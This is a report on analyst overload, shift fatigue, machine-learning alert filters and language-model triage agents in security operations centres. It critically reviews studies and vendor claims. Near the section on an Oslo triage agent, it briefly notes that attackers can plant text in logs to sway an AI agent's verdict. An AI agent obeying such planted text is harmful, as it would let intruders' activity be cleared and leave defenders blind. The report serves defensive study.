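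Government work can make this knowledge harder to get. One analyst at a public-sector body said the centre had no SIEM because new technology arrived there slowly. Staff had to open each tool's logs separately, which slowed detection and triage. An engineer at the same centre said some customers classified their network diagrams so highly that an analyst might never see them. Others mentioned tight budgets and the difficulty of recruiting people with security clearance. These accounts come from a handful of people, but they suggest that secrecy can add directly to overload by withholding facts that analysts need to close an alert.

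In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one centre real alarms from that centre and asked whether each pointed to a true security problem and why. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could seldom justify their decisions correctly.

The 83% figure combines attacks recognised with harmless alarms correctly dismissed, so it would be a mistake to use it in the staffing models as the share of attacks an analyst recognises. If nine alarms in ten were harmless, an analyst who dismissed them all would be right 90% of the time and catch no attacks. The finding on explanations is more useful for shift work, because an analyst who can't say why a login looks wrong will struggle to put the reason in a note for the next shift.

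### Burnout that starts with management

Alerts are only one source of burnout. Sathya Chandran Sundaramurthy and colleagues based *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015) on an anthropological study of a corporate operations centre. The study lasted more than six months, according to Kokulu and colleagues. Alahmadi and colleagues say the model addresses burnout caused by management, including the way managers assess analysts' performance, as distinct from burnout caused by a flood of false positives.

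The two causes can reinforce each other. Some centres judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which gives an analyst more credit for closing 20 routine alerts than for spending the same hour on one puzzling login. The managers Kokulu and colleagues interviewed used measures such as tickets per analyst and average time to closure. Half of the analysts called their centre's measures ineffective, compared with a tenth of the managers. One analyst complained that event counts included false positives and mainly served to make the centre appear to be improving.

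The managers and analysts differed over automation. Seven of the nine managers who answered thought their centre had too little of it, compared with a third of the analysts. One analyst said that managers cared more about automation than about the work and didn't realise that quality was falling. The groups were small and the interviews predate language-model assistants, but the gap is still a reason to ask analysts as well as their managers whether a new tool has reduced the workload.

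### Fatigue and frustration among NSA operators

The strongest national-security evidence concerns people who carry out what the NSA calls tactical cyber operations, using technical tools to achieve a specific effect on a network. *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)* (Dykstra and Paul, 2018) describes a short questionnaire for measuring the strain of this work. At four NSA sites, 126 operators completed 361 surveys during study periods of three to five weeks. The average operation lasted 5.1 hours.

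Operators fill in one part of NSA's *Cyber Operations Stress Survey* just before an operation and the other immediately after it. They rate their fatigue on a scale adapted from a US Air Force scale for pilots, with labels running from "fully alert, wide awake" to "exhausted, unable to function effectively". For frustration, they rate how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed" they are. After the operation, they answer questions from NASA's Task Load Index about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think the task went. All the scales have 20 points.

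Paul and Dykstra's *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations* reports that average fatigue rose from 6.19 before an operation to 9.47 after it, and frustration from 6.57 to 9.02. The paper gives these increases as 16% and 12%, calculated as shares of the 20-point scale. Relative to the starting scores, they are 53% and 37%. If the seven fatigue labels are evenly spaced, the average operator went from roughly "okay, somewhat fresh" to "a little tired", which is a clear change within one working day but far from exhaustion. Paul's *Understanding Operator Fatigue, Frustration, and Cognitive Workload in Tactical Cybersecurity Operations* (2017), an earlier report from the same research, also describes significant increases over the course of an operation.

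The increases are very unlikely to be due to chance, although the significance tests treat each survey as independent even though many operators completed several. Dykstra and Paul found no significant differences between the four sites on any of the measures, which makes it less likely that one badly run office produced the result.

Fatigue and frustration rose more in longer operations, and Paul and Dykstra conclude that the two begin to compound after five hours. The correlations with length were modest, between 0.2 and 0.4, and length accounts for at most about 13% of the variation in either. Five hours is a sensible point to plan a break, but longer operations may also be harder, so the study doesn't show that cutting the same operation short would have left the operator fresher.

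It also does not show that tired operators did worse. Operators rated their own success at 14.2 out of 20 on average, and the rating was almost unrelated to mental demand, time pressure or effort. It fell only as frustration rose. Dykstra and Paul suggest that a culture in which failure is not an option affected these answers. Nobody scored the operations independently, so the operators may have performed as well as they believed, or fatigue may have made their mistakes harder to notice.

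The overall workload score of 44.55 out of 100 may overstate workload. It is the plain average of the six published component scores, rescaled to 100, and one of those components is self-rated success. The usual index counts poor performance as workload, but here a high rating appears to mean success, so operators who felt successful would seem more heavily loaded. Reversing that component would lower the total to about 38. Dykstra and Paul cite another team's scores of 51.94 for network triage and 40.04 for escalation, but they also say that the same team found workload increasing from triage to escalation, which contradicts those scores. These totals are therefore a poor basis for concluding that triage is harder or easier than an NSA operation.

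Tactical operators also do different work from analysts in operations centres. An operator has a task with a defined start and end, and has to be fast and precise because a longer operation carries a greater risk of detection. Dykstra and Paul compare this to flying a fighter or performing surgery. In operations centres, they write, analysts have to stay vigilant, alert volumes are growing and monitoring is incomplete, but there is usually no severe time pressure unless an attack is in progress. A tier 1 analyst on a quiet night is more likely to suffer from monotony than from the strain of a single difficult task. A centre's manager therefore can't use the NSA figures to predict how tired that analyst will be at 05:00.

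The study's method applies to other centres better than its numbers do. A government centre could easily hand out the same form at the start and end of each shift, then compare scores from before and after it introduces an AI agent. Its managers would have to be willing to act on the results. NSA operators were hard to recruit and at first doubted that the research would change anything. Their attitude improved after the researchers shared early findings with them and operational policy changed as a result.

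### Nights, long shifts and handovers

Dykstra and Paul cite US Air Force research that found shift work, shift changes and hours worked all contributed to high stress and burnout among cyber warfare operators. This government evidence bears directly on rotas, but it concerns operators' wellbeing rather than how many alerts they judged correctly. The NSA operators also worked irregular schedules. The researchers asked them when they had arrived at the office and when they had last had a day off, because someone who starts an operation after six hours of other work is already tired.

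The commercial interviews contain only incidental evidence on working hours. One manager told Kokulu and colleagues that he recommended time off to employees who had worked six or seven weeks straight. Neither Kokulu and colleagues nor Alahmadi and colleagues published any interview questions about night work, shift length or handover, so their interviewees' silence on handovers is not evidence that handovers go well.

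Both studies contain examples of context lost between teams. An analyst at the public-sector body without a SIEM said a new security tool had caused a surge of unusual network traffic that used up the team's time. Nobody had told the team about the tool, and the networking team at the next desks did not know about it either. A manager in the Kokulu study said the people who detected attacks and those who responded to them used separate ticketing systems. Another said messages got lost between a client's IT and security staff, so the centre received alerts from devices it had never agreed to monitor.

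None of these losses happened at a change of shift, but night and day analysts depend on the same kind of record. If colleagues at neighbouring desks fail to pass on a planned change, analysts who overlap for half an hour at 08:00 probably don't pass on everything either.

A security chief at the British defence organisation said his small in-house centre could manage with less written procedure because an analyst who was unsure about an alert could turn round and ask the manager sitting three feet away. That works only while the manager is there. In a centre where tier 1 covers the night alone, the analyst has to wait, wake somebody or decide without help, and the day shift will later see what the analyst decided but not how unsure they were.

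Ndichu and colleagues define decision quality degradation as an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift minus their accuracy at a given hour into it. Measuring it would settle much of the question of how overload and shift work affect analysts. To support the claim that accuracy declines, they cite analysts' own perceptions and practitioner reports, which are weak evidence for the size of any decline because tired people are often poor judges of their own performance.

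Seeded test attacks could supply better data. A centre that already inserts them could record the hour of the shift at which each one arrived, whether it crossed a handover and whether an analyst recognised it. Night staff are often less experienced, so any comparison of night with day would need to account for that. If analysts recognised 90% of seeded attacks by day and 80% by night, a centre would need roughly 200 seeded attacks on each shift to have a good chance of telling the difference from luck.

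### Survey figures and where they come from

Industry surveys reach far more people than interviewers can, but their headline figures are often quoted without the survey questions. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites the 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, for the claim that two-thirds of operations centre teams can't keep up with their alerts. He adds that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated.

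Respondents who say their centre isn't keeping pace could mean that a backlog lasts an hour or that it never clears. A manager seeking a budget and an analyst finishing a bad week may also answer differently about the same centre. The two-thirds figure suggests that the complaint is common, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the centres miss or show whether government teams are better or worse off than commercial ones.

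One of the most widely repeated claims is that analysts ignore 62% of alerts. Elastic, which sells security software, attributes the figure to a 2024 survey in its blog post *How to reduce alert overload in defence SOCs*. The footnote cites a market news item about someone else's survey, *Survey Shows 62% of SOC Alerts are Ignored*, from MSSP Alert and CyberRisk Alliance. The figure may come from a poll of hundreds of security professionals by Vectra, another vendor, which Dark Reading covered in *SOC Teams*, but that link is unconfirmed. Vectra's respondents complained that false positives were burning them out and letting real threats through. Elastic's post is aimed at defence centres, but nothing in its citation ties the figure to them.

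So the number probably does come from a survey, but survey answers are estimates, not counts from a log. The number is at least plausible, since the three analysts in the worked example left about two-thirds of their filtered queue unread. As in that example, the danger of leaving alerts unread depends on how well the centre ranks them.

The companion claim, that accuracy drops by 40% after extended shifts, is much weaker. Elastic puts it in the same sentence and under the same footnote, but the title of the cited news item mentions only ignored alerts. Measuring a fall in accuracy requires giving analysts alerts with known answers at different points in a shift and scoring the results. A questionnaire can't do that, and Elastic names no study that did. The post doesn't define an extended shift or specify whether the 40% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points, so an analyst who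 starts at 90% could fall to 54% or to 50%. A primary study may exist, but until it is found, no government centre should use the 40% figure to set shift lengths or to justify handing night-time triage to software.

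## Alert filters measured on live alert streams

Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) report in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* that an alert filter at Sophos, a commercial security company, closed 61% of alerts over six months, with an estimated miss rate of 1.36%. The filter imitates analysts' past decisions, so a trial of it mainly measures how closely it matches analysts and reveals much less about attacks they would also have missed. When Ghifiardi applied two filters built for a telecoms company to a government health agency's alerts, both did worse than chance.

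### From past decisions to a score

Sophos analysts monitor the networks of many client organisations. They either put an alert into an investigation, which goes to the client with suggested remedies, or close it as harmless. AACT predicts which an analyst would do.

The system first finds earlier alerts that are similar to the new one. Two alerts count as similar if they report the same kind of behaviour, or if they name the same user, machine or other item on one client's network. To compare behaviour, the system sorts alerts into categories by the tool and rule that raised them or, if that isn't possible, by title. Six months of alerts produced about 4,000 categories.

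It then counts what analysts did with the similar alerts over the past day, week and month. Suppose analysts at the department with the 03:00 foreign login had investigated 2 of the last 200 alerts about unusual sign-in countries. The investigation rate for that category would be 1%, which suggests this is another official travelling. But if the only other alert about this official's account that day had led to an investigation, the account's rate would be 100%. AACT uses both rates, along with the time since the category last appeared on that network, the number of items the alert names, and how late in a typical attack the activity would come.

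A model made of many small decision trees turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that an analyst would investigate the alert. Turcotte and colleagues always trained the model on older alerts and tested it on newer ones. Shuffling the two together would have let the model learn from decisions that analysts made after some of the test alerts had arrived.

The centre then sets a threshold, and the software closes any alert that scores below it before a person sees it. With a threshold of 0.5, AACT would have closed more than a fifth of the alerts that analysts chose to investigate. With a more cautious threshold, it closed 34% of the test alerts, including 1.5% of those worth investigating. The 34% looks low partly because the test left out 728,834 alerts that the live system had already closed, which were presumably the easy ones. Ndichu and colleagues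 give 2% as the usual ceiling for missed threats in production systems, so a centre has to accept a fairly long queue to keep misses low.

AACT sends an analyst every alert above the threshold, in order of score, with the main reasons for the score, such as a high investigation rate for that category. It scores every alert, even one unlike anything in its records, whereas other systems can abstain.

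DeepCASE, which van Ede and colleagues published in 2022, is one of these. A neural network examines the alerts that came shortly before a given alert on the same machine and estimates how much each one matters as context. The system groups sequences with similar patterns. Analysts then read a few sequences from each group, ten in the procedure that Turcotte and colleagues describe, and their label applies to the whole group. The software closes a later sequence if it matches a harmless group, and sends it to a person if it matches no group closely enough.

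Grouping alerts can save more work than scoring alone because one human decision may settle hundreds of them, but it can also be slow. In *Carbon Filter*, Inam, Oliver and colleagues (2025) write that tracing each alert back through a machine's recorded history takes far too long for the live data streams most of the industry now uses.

### Mistakes the filter copies

If analysts recognise 90% of attacks, the other 10% enter the records as harmless activity. A filter trained on those records will tend to close similar attacks in future, and its developers will count each closure as correct. Once the filter closes these alerts by itself, no analyst gets another chance to notice the mistake.

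To guard against this loop, Sophos leaves out automatically closed alerts when it retrains the model and sends analysts a sample of the alerts the filter would have closed. Both measures help when the filter has drifted from the analysts' judgement, but neither helps if the analysts repeat the same mistake.

Wrong labels can also take effect quickly. AACT updates its counts within five minutes, so a tired analyst who closes an alert about a real attack at 03:00 could lower the score of a related alert at 03:10. The filter is known to have missed two incidents entirely, and Turcotte and colleagues traced both to wrong labels by analysts. They suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to verdicts that several analysts share. Clients report most wrong labels, which gives Sophos a source of correction outside its own centre, but they can only report attacks they have noticed.

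A small blind test in Ghifiardi's study suggests that labels can be very unreliable. Four analysts at an Indonesian telecoms operator reviewed 6,002 alerts in four separate queues. On the comparison queue, whose alerts had not been selected by any filter, the analysts agreed with each other no more often than chance would predict. The share of escalated alerts that were threats according to the recorded verdicts ranged from 14% to 80%, depending on the analyst. A test of four people at one company can't establish how often analysts disagree in general, but a filter trained on labels like these would learn largely from noise.

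The same study also has the opposite problem, because analysts' verdicts are suspiciously easy to predict. The operator's SIEM assigns every alert a category. Given one alert that analysts had judged a threat and one they had judged harmless, the category alone would rank the pair correctly about 99.5% of the time. The categories may be very good, analysts may be accepting them without much further checking, or engineers may have revised them over the years to match past verdicts. Ghifiardi confirmed that the filters' code used a fixed table to convert categories into numbers, which rules out the most direct form of circularity, and recommends an audit to check for other forms. If analysts were mostly accepting the category, a filter trained on their verdicts would add little beyond the category itself.

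### Networks that change

A filter's records also go out of date. When a department moves its email to a new provider, for example, the old alert categories may disappear and new ones may appear with no history. Attackers change their methods too. Ndichu and colleagues describe software that monitors a filter's predictions for signs of this drift and prompts retraining, but found little research that follows filters over long periods.

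AACT avoids some of this decay by not memorising particular addresses or accounts. An address may be hostile this week and harmless next month, so the model uses the share of recent alerts about that address that analysts investigated, which changes as they work. AACT works less well for a category or account with no recent history, because it sets the investigation rate to zero, the same value it gives to one that analysts have always dismissed. Other inputs, including the category's record at other clients, can still raise the score. Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that a default based on prior expectations would be more principled.

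This matters more in government than the average miss rate suggests. A state attacker can use a method that has no history anywhere, or one whose history is almost entirely harmless, such as signing in through a privacy service popular with travelling officials. Turcotte and colleagues consider deliberate evasion a low risk because an attacker would have to keep producing activity that analysts label as harmless. That is reasonable for most criminals, but less reassuring for an intruder who has an official's valid password and is prepared to behave like that official for months.

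### The few studies that used real alerts

Ndichu and colleagues at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) and Kobe University screened 1,842 records and kept 119, of which 87 were core studies with measured results. Only nine of the 87 used real alert data from an operations centre or tested a tool in operation. Another 65 used public benchmarks, and 13 used simulations or very limited data. Only one of the 87 tested its method in more than one environment.

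Of the nine, one is a count of alerts at the Illinois supercomputing centre, which didn't test a tool. Two concern language-model assistants and come from a vendor and a preprint. The other six are peer-reviewed field studies of filtering or ranking, and the survey's own authors co-wrote four of them. They disclose this and had colleagues who were not involved in those four studies grade them, but nobody independently repeated the grading. Without the four studies, the top grade would contain only DeepCASE and a 2024 study of one centre by Ghadermazi and colleagues. The overlap is a reason to be cautious about how highly the survey ranks its authors' filters. It doesn't weaken the finding that field evidence is scarce, because excluding their studies would leave even less.

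Ban, Ndichu and colleagues tested one of those filters on a single organisation's alerts in *Combat Security Alert Fatigue with AI-Assisted Techniques* (2021). According to the survey, the filter identified 99.598% of highly critical alerts, with a false positive rate of 0.001%. If a filter performed this well on every attack in the worked example, about nine in ten alerts left in the queue would be real. But the result covers one class of alert, and the researchers did not publish the features they used, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

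Two years later, a NICT team combined filtering and grouping in *Breaking Alert Fatigue* (2023). Its filter uses a learning method that weights some mistakes more heavily than others, because real attacks are rare. A second step summarises alerts that are close together in time and place. According to the survey, false positives fell by 53%, but nobody tested whether the improvement lasted.

The survey gives its top grade only to studies in which analysts took part in the validation, so both filters were probably judged against analysts' labels. If so, a filter that dismissed an attack the analysts had labelled harmless would have been scored as correct. The 53% fall in false positives also doesn't show how many attacks the filter removed.

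### DeepCASE and a test with known attacks

DeepCASE had the most striking of the older results. According to Ndichu and colleagues, it cut analysts' workload by 90.53% on data that included real enterprise alerts and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. Its method also used analysts' labels, so an attack that nobody had recognised could not have counted as an underestimate.

Turcotte and colleagues later compared DeepCASE with AACT on public data from the Austrian Institute of Technology. The institute had run scripted attacks on eight simulated networks over about three weeks in 2022. Because it launched the attacks itself, it knew which alerts they caused, so a missed attack would show up in the results. However, the alerts are far less varied than those in a working centre.

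| Method | Attack alerts missed | Alerts removed from the queue |
|---|---|---|
| AACT | 9.0% | 95.5% |
| Past share of malicious alerts in the category | 12.4% | 95.5% |
| DeepCASE, counting unjudged alerts as missed | 33.0% | 89.7% |
| DeepCASE, leaving out unjudged alerts | 6.8% | not reported |

The 33% figure makes DeepCASE look worse than it was. On average, the system did not judge 8,558 alerts in each test, and three-quarters of those came from attacks. A centre using DeepCASE as designed would send these alerts to analysts rather than lose them. Among the alerts it did judge, DeepCASE missed a smaller share of attacks than AACT did, although that comparison favours DeepCASE because AACT had to judge the hard cases too. Turcotte and colleagues also ran DeepCASE on its default settings and had too little data to train a separate model for each network.

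The method in the second row of the table may be the most useful for a manager with a small budget. It needs no machine learning, only a record of how often each kind of alert has turned out to be malicious. On these simple data, it removed as many alerts as AACT and missed only slightly more attacks.

In *CT0* (2026), a trained model without such a record ranked 47,064 groups of alerts from the same Austrian collection, using little more than the text of each alert's signature and a rough count. When it chose about a quarter of the groups for review, it found only 6.0% of those linked to attacks. Ranking the groups by count alone found 42.4%, and choosing at random would have found about 25%. This test and the previous one used different measures and can't be compared directly, but together they suggest that knowing how similar alerts turned out helps more than a sophisticated model. *CT0*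 is also valuable because it reports a negative result, and Ndichu and colleagues found very few of those in this field.

### Six months at Sophos

AACT's live trial is stronger evidence than any of these tests because the filter changed what analysts saw. The filter processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months. Sophos checked it by having analysts handle a sample of the alerts it would have closed, spread across all categories so that common ones didn't crowd out rare ones. The 1.36% miss rate comes from that sample.

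The paper doesn't make clear what the 1.36% is a percentage of. If it is the share of closed alerts that an analyst would have investigated, the filter wrongly closed about 26,000 alerts in six months. If it is the share of alerts worth investigating that the filter closed, and these were as common as in the researchers' six-month data set, the number is about 5,700. Turcotte and colleagues say the errors came to less than one alert per client per week, which fits either reading if Sophos has enough clients. They also don't give the sample size or explain how they corrected for over-sampling rare categories.

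A missed alert doesn't necessarily mean a missed attack. In all but two of the known cases, the same attack raised other alerts that the filter passed on to analysts. This is a strength of filtering individual alerts, since an intrusion that raises many alerts gives the centre several chances to catch it. But the two complete misses are only the ones Sophos learned of through its sample or later reports. A careful intruder may raise only one alert, and if the filter closes it, analysts may have no other sign of the attack.

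Checking a sample of closed alerts works at Sophos because alerts worth investigating are common there. Analysts investigated 13% of the alerts in the data set, which had already been filtered. On either reading of the miss rate, 1,000 closed alerts would contain at least a few that an analyst would have wanted to investigate, whereas the worked example needed a sample of about 3 million. A government centre would still need seeded attacks to find out whether its filter closes the rare alert caused by a foreign intelligence service.

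Analysts continued to judge the alerts throughout. Turcotte and colleagues defend the miss rate partly by arguing that people also mislabel more alerts as their queues grow. That is plausible, and the filter could therefore have improved detection overall by leaving analysts more time. The trial had no comparison group working without the filter, so it can't show whether that happened. Turcotte and colleagues report that Sophos became noticeably quicker to notify clients, but they give no figures.

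### From a telecoms operator to a government agency

Ghifiardi's 2026 study used real alerts but was retrospective, so its filters never changed an analyst's queue. It trained them on 270 days of alerts from the Indonesian telecoms operator and tested them on the next 90 days. Analysts had judged about half of the test alerts to be threats. The study treated their verdicts as correct, so it could not count a filter as missing an attack that the analysts had also dismissed.

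The study compared three kinds of filter. An isolation forest looks for alerts that are easy to separate from the rest, an autoencoder looks for alerts unlike past harmless ones, and a reinforcement-learning model learns which actions earn a reward. In the main comparison, none of the 32 groups of similar alerts that the reinforcement-learning model ranked highest counted as harmless. But when the study counted individual alerts, half of the 10,487 that this model ranked highest were harmless, the same share that random selection would give. Ghifiardi prefers the count by group because many alerts have identical features and receive tied scores. Analysts usually have to deal with alerts one at a time, though, so the count of individual alerts is a better guide to their workload.

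The three filters also picked almost entirely different alerts. Ghifiardi calls this "coverage insurance" because one filter may catch what another misses, but some of the difference looks more like poor selection. The reinforcement-learning model picked some alerts that neither the isolation forest nor the autoencoder picked, and only 29% of these were threats, compared with about half of all alerts in the test.

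Ghifiardi then applied the isolation forest and the autoencoder, without retraining, to 237,783 alerts from an Indonesian government health agency. Threats made up 61% of the 33,289 alerts that the isolation forest ranked highest, and 63% of the same number ranked highest by the autoencoder. Of all the agency's alerts, 66% were threats, so an analyst would have found slightly more threats by choosing 33,289 alerts at random.

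The test was harsh because the agency used a different SIEM, which did not record some of the information the filters needed. For instance, an unrelated "credibility" rating had to replace the direction of network traffic. The result shows what could go wrong if a national agency built one filter and gave it to every department without first matching their data and retraining it on local verdicts, but it does not show that filters fail in government centres.

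The mix of the agency's alerts also changed quickly, with threats falling from 80.5% of the total in November 2025 to 55.5% in January 2026. Over the same months, the harmless share of the alerts selected by the isolation forest rose from 27% to 49%. Ghifiardi attributes this rise to the changing mix, not to any decay in the model, and found stable results across three successive months at the telecoms operator. Whatever the cause, a threshold chosen in November would have needed checking again by January.

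### Stellar Cyber's 99.7% agreement

Vendors make much larger claims and give much less detail. Before a trade show in August 2026, the security company Stellar Cyber announced that its automatic triage tool had agreed with human analysts' verdicts 99.7% of the time during 124 days of customer trials.

Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* gives the underlying counts. The tool evaluated 138,475 alerts, closed 8,047 as false positives and escalated 1,875 as real threats. The article describes the closures as 64% of the tool's verdicts, which implies about 12,600 verdicts, or 9% of the alerts evaluated. The escalations were 15% of the verdicts, and the remaining 2,650 or so were presumably alerts the tool logged as informational. The article does not explain what happened to the other 126,000 alerts.

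The company's announcement, published by Help Net Security as *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, applies the 64% to all 138,475 alerts. That would mean about 88,600 closures, 11 times the number in the other article, so they can't both be right. The other article's detailed count is easier to believe, because 8,047 and 1,875 match the published percentages only if there were about 12,600 verdicts.

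The 99.7% figure is ambiguous in the same way. If it refers to 12,600 verdicts, the tool and the analysts disagreed roughly 38 times. If it refers to every alert, they disagreed roughly 415 times. If every disagreement was a real attack that the tool had closed, and every escalation was correct, the tool would have missed 2% of the attacks on the first reading and 18% on the second. A buyer can't tell a good filter from a poor one without knowing which reading is correct and what the disagreements were about.

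Agreement with analysts also doesn't prove accuracy, because the tool and the analysts may both close an alert about a real attack. Neither article states whether the analysts decided before seeing the tool's verdict, or whether the company counted an alert as agreement when nobody objected. Sophos at least sent analysts a sample of the alerts its filter would have closed and reported the error rate.

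The announcement calls the study independent but doesn't say who carried it out. It says customers submitted the reports behind the findings, while the other article says customers received them. Neither names a government customer. The announcement also says the tool's models learned from real phishing patterns, so the results may not apply to alerts about a suspicious login or an intruder moving between servers.

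The claimed time saving is also hard to assess. The 8,047 closures over 124 days average 65 a day across all the customers. At ten minutes each, they would save about 11 hours a day, enough to give about four analysts the advertised 19 minutes an hour, but neither article gives the number of analysts who took part.

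## Language-model assistants and agents in analysts' hands

An analyst with a language-model assistant still runs the queries herself, while an AI agent runs them for her and uses each result to choose the next one. If the intruder in the 03:00 case has set up a rule that forwards the official's mail, an analyst who has found the rule could paste it into an assistant and ask what it does. An agent could find the rule by itself and report that the account is probably compromised.

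An analyst who asks an assistant about a rule can check the answer against the rule itself. To check an agent's conclusion, she also has to find out what the agent examined and what it left out.

Trials provide stronger evidence that these tools save time than that they improve verdicts. The main trials were run at a security company, at a university and by Microsoft itself, none of them in a government centre.

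### One alert through an agent's investigation

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes each step of a simple agent built at the University of Oslo and Norway's defence research establishment. The agent starts with a web-server alert that reads only "Suspicious behaviour". The researchers invented the alert but took the logs from a public collection that includes a staged attack. The logs cover the 25 minutes before the alert and the five minutes after it.

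The software first runs a fixed query that counts the recorded events and lists the most common warnings and network addresses. The language model uses this overview to plan the investigation. It chooses up to four ready-made queries, such as one that lists the web pages involved in warnings, and may write one database query of its own. It must also choose keywords, such as "failure", for searching the plain-text logs.

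Ordinary code then runs the plan. It accepts only queries that read data, keeps them within the half-hour and limits each to a handful of rows. A badly written query therefore can't change any data, but the model receives only a small sample of the logs.

Next, the model summarises the results. In a separate step, it uses the summary to classify the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain, or requests one more round of evidence. This step has no access to the logs, so a clue missing from the summary can't affect the verdict. The model also gives a confidence score between 0 and 1, but nobody has checked how often its verdicts are right at each score.

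In one run, the logs recorded 286 failed logins for a user called daryl. The agent's verdict was "malicious", with a confidence of 0.9. In its case note, the agent named password guessing as the probable method, cited the failed logins, and advised resetting daryl's password and requiring a second login check. A tier 1 analyst could use most of this, but she might notice that the note gives the source of the logins as 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, which doesn't show where the attacker was.

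Eilertsen and colleagues ran four models 100 times each on the half-hour with the attack and 100 times on a quiet half-hour from the same server. The table gives the number of runs that ended in each verdict:

| Model | Attack: malicious | Attack: uncertain | Attack: benign | Quiet: benign | Quiet: uncertain | Quiet: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
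| Qwen3 30B | 95 | 2 | 3 | 85 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 | 6 | 0 | 89 | 10 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 | 15 | 4 | 52 | 48 | 0 |

GPT-5-mini detected the attack every time but never cleared the quiet server, even though it requested more evidence in 98 of those 100 runs. A centre that used it this way would still need people to read every harmless alert. If Qwen3's rates held for the filtered queue in the earlier worked example, it would cut the alerts people had to read from 1,010 a day to about 160, but it would also wrongly close a real one every three or four days.

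There is little reason to expect those rates to hold. The 100 runs show how consistently a model handled one attack, not how many kinds it could recognise. The attack also suited the agent's instructions, which told it to look for repeated failed logins. An intruder who signs in once with the right password produces no failed logins.

The investigation did make a difference, because without it, when the models saw only the alert and the overview, none ever called the attack malicious. Eilertsen and colleagues write that all the models called it benign, but in the published results three of the four mostly answered "uncertain". That answer would at least have sent the alert to a person.

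Attackers can also put text in the logs that may sway the model's verdict, a risk that Eilertsen and colleagues leave to future work. They chose small, cheap models, one of them from March 2024. A stronger model might do considerably better, but it is still unknown whether it would clear more harmless alerts without missing subtler attacks.

### What analysts asked GPT-4

Analysts with a plain assistant mostly used it to understand and write things. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. More than half the analysts were tier 1, and all worked at eSentire, a company that monitors its clients' networks around the clock.

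About 31% of the queries concerned commands. Analysts typically pasted in an instruction someone had run on a computer and asked what it did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, often with a request as short as "make this better", and 11% concerned scripts and other code. Most exchanges were brief, and three-quarters of those that went beyond a single question had only two or three.

Only 4% of requests were for a direct answer, according to Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4*. *AI cybersecurity study*, by CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the work, concludes that analysts preferred evidence and context that supported their own decisions.

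The set-up may explain part of this more simply. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or the company's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. An analyst who can't show the assistant a client's logs has little reason to ask it whether the client is under attack. The record is therefore good evidence of how analysts use an isolated assistant, but weaker evidence that they would turn down a verdict from an agent that had read the logs.

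Use was also very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. But daily queries grew from fewer than 10 in the first summer to more than 30 by early 2024, so at least some analysts found the assistant worth returning to. Singh and colleagues did not grade GPT-4's answers, so we can't tell from the study how often it explained a command wrongly or whether anyone noticed. The model dates from June 2023, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. CSIRO plans a follow-up based on two years of data.

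One small trial suggests that an assistant can help people by pointing them to the right evidence, even if it gives no verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that isn't a language model but suggests which facts about an alert to examine and shows how they count for and against each type of attack. With its help, 13 people who were not security analysts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and 24% faster. Experienced analysts may gain less, because they already know where to look.

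### Speed and correctness in Microsoft's first trials

Microsoft measured both speed and correctness in a trial of its own product, Copilot, an assistant built into its security software. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) recruited 149 novices with basic IT skills in October 2023 and 147 security professionals over the following months. They gave Copilot to a random half of each group. All participants investigated a simulated ransomware attack and a simulated email fraud, answered multiple-choice questions and wrote a summary.

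| Task | Novices: accuracy | Novices: time saved | Professionals: accuracy | Professionals: time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining scripts | +34% | 22.0% | +12% | 10.1%* |
| Establishing what happened | +25% | 16.7% | −1%* | 20.5% |
| Choosing a response | +43% | 19.2%* | +1%* | −26.3% |
| Overall | +35% | 25.9% | +7% | 23.1% |

The differences marked with an asterisk could easily be due to chance. The overall time savings also include the written summary.

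Copilot made both professionals and novices about a quarter faster, but it improved the professionals' accuracy only slightly. Their average score rose from 9.07 to 9.74 out of 15, so even with Copilot they missed about a third of the points. The novices' average score rose from 7.15 to 9.67, a gain of 35%, but Microsoft (2024) gives the gain as 44% in a summary of its Copilot experiments. Edelman and colleagues had revised an earlier draft after changing how they cleaned the data, which may explain the difference.

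Novices with Copilot also outscored professionals with Copilot on the questions about what had happened, by 3.59 to 3.13 out of 5. Scores may therefore have depended more on reading Copilot's output than on experience. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks matched Copilot's abilities more closely than real work would. The professionals also had to work without their usual tools.

The evidence for using Copilot is weakest for choosing a response, the task closest to containment. Copilot made professionals slower at this task and had no clear effect on their accuracy. Part of the delay came from the software, which often took more than 20 seconds to open, and this was the shortest task. A faster version could remove the delay, but these results give no sign that it would improve the choice.

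Copilot did best on the written summary. Professionals using it included an average of 6.95 of 15 key facts, compared with 4.67 without it, and they could paste in Copilot's summary. A language model marked the summaries, and the researchers did not ask it to look for unsupported claims. A summary with seven true facts and one invented one would therefore have lost no marks for content. In a handover note, an invented fact could lead the day shift to investigate the wrong machine.

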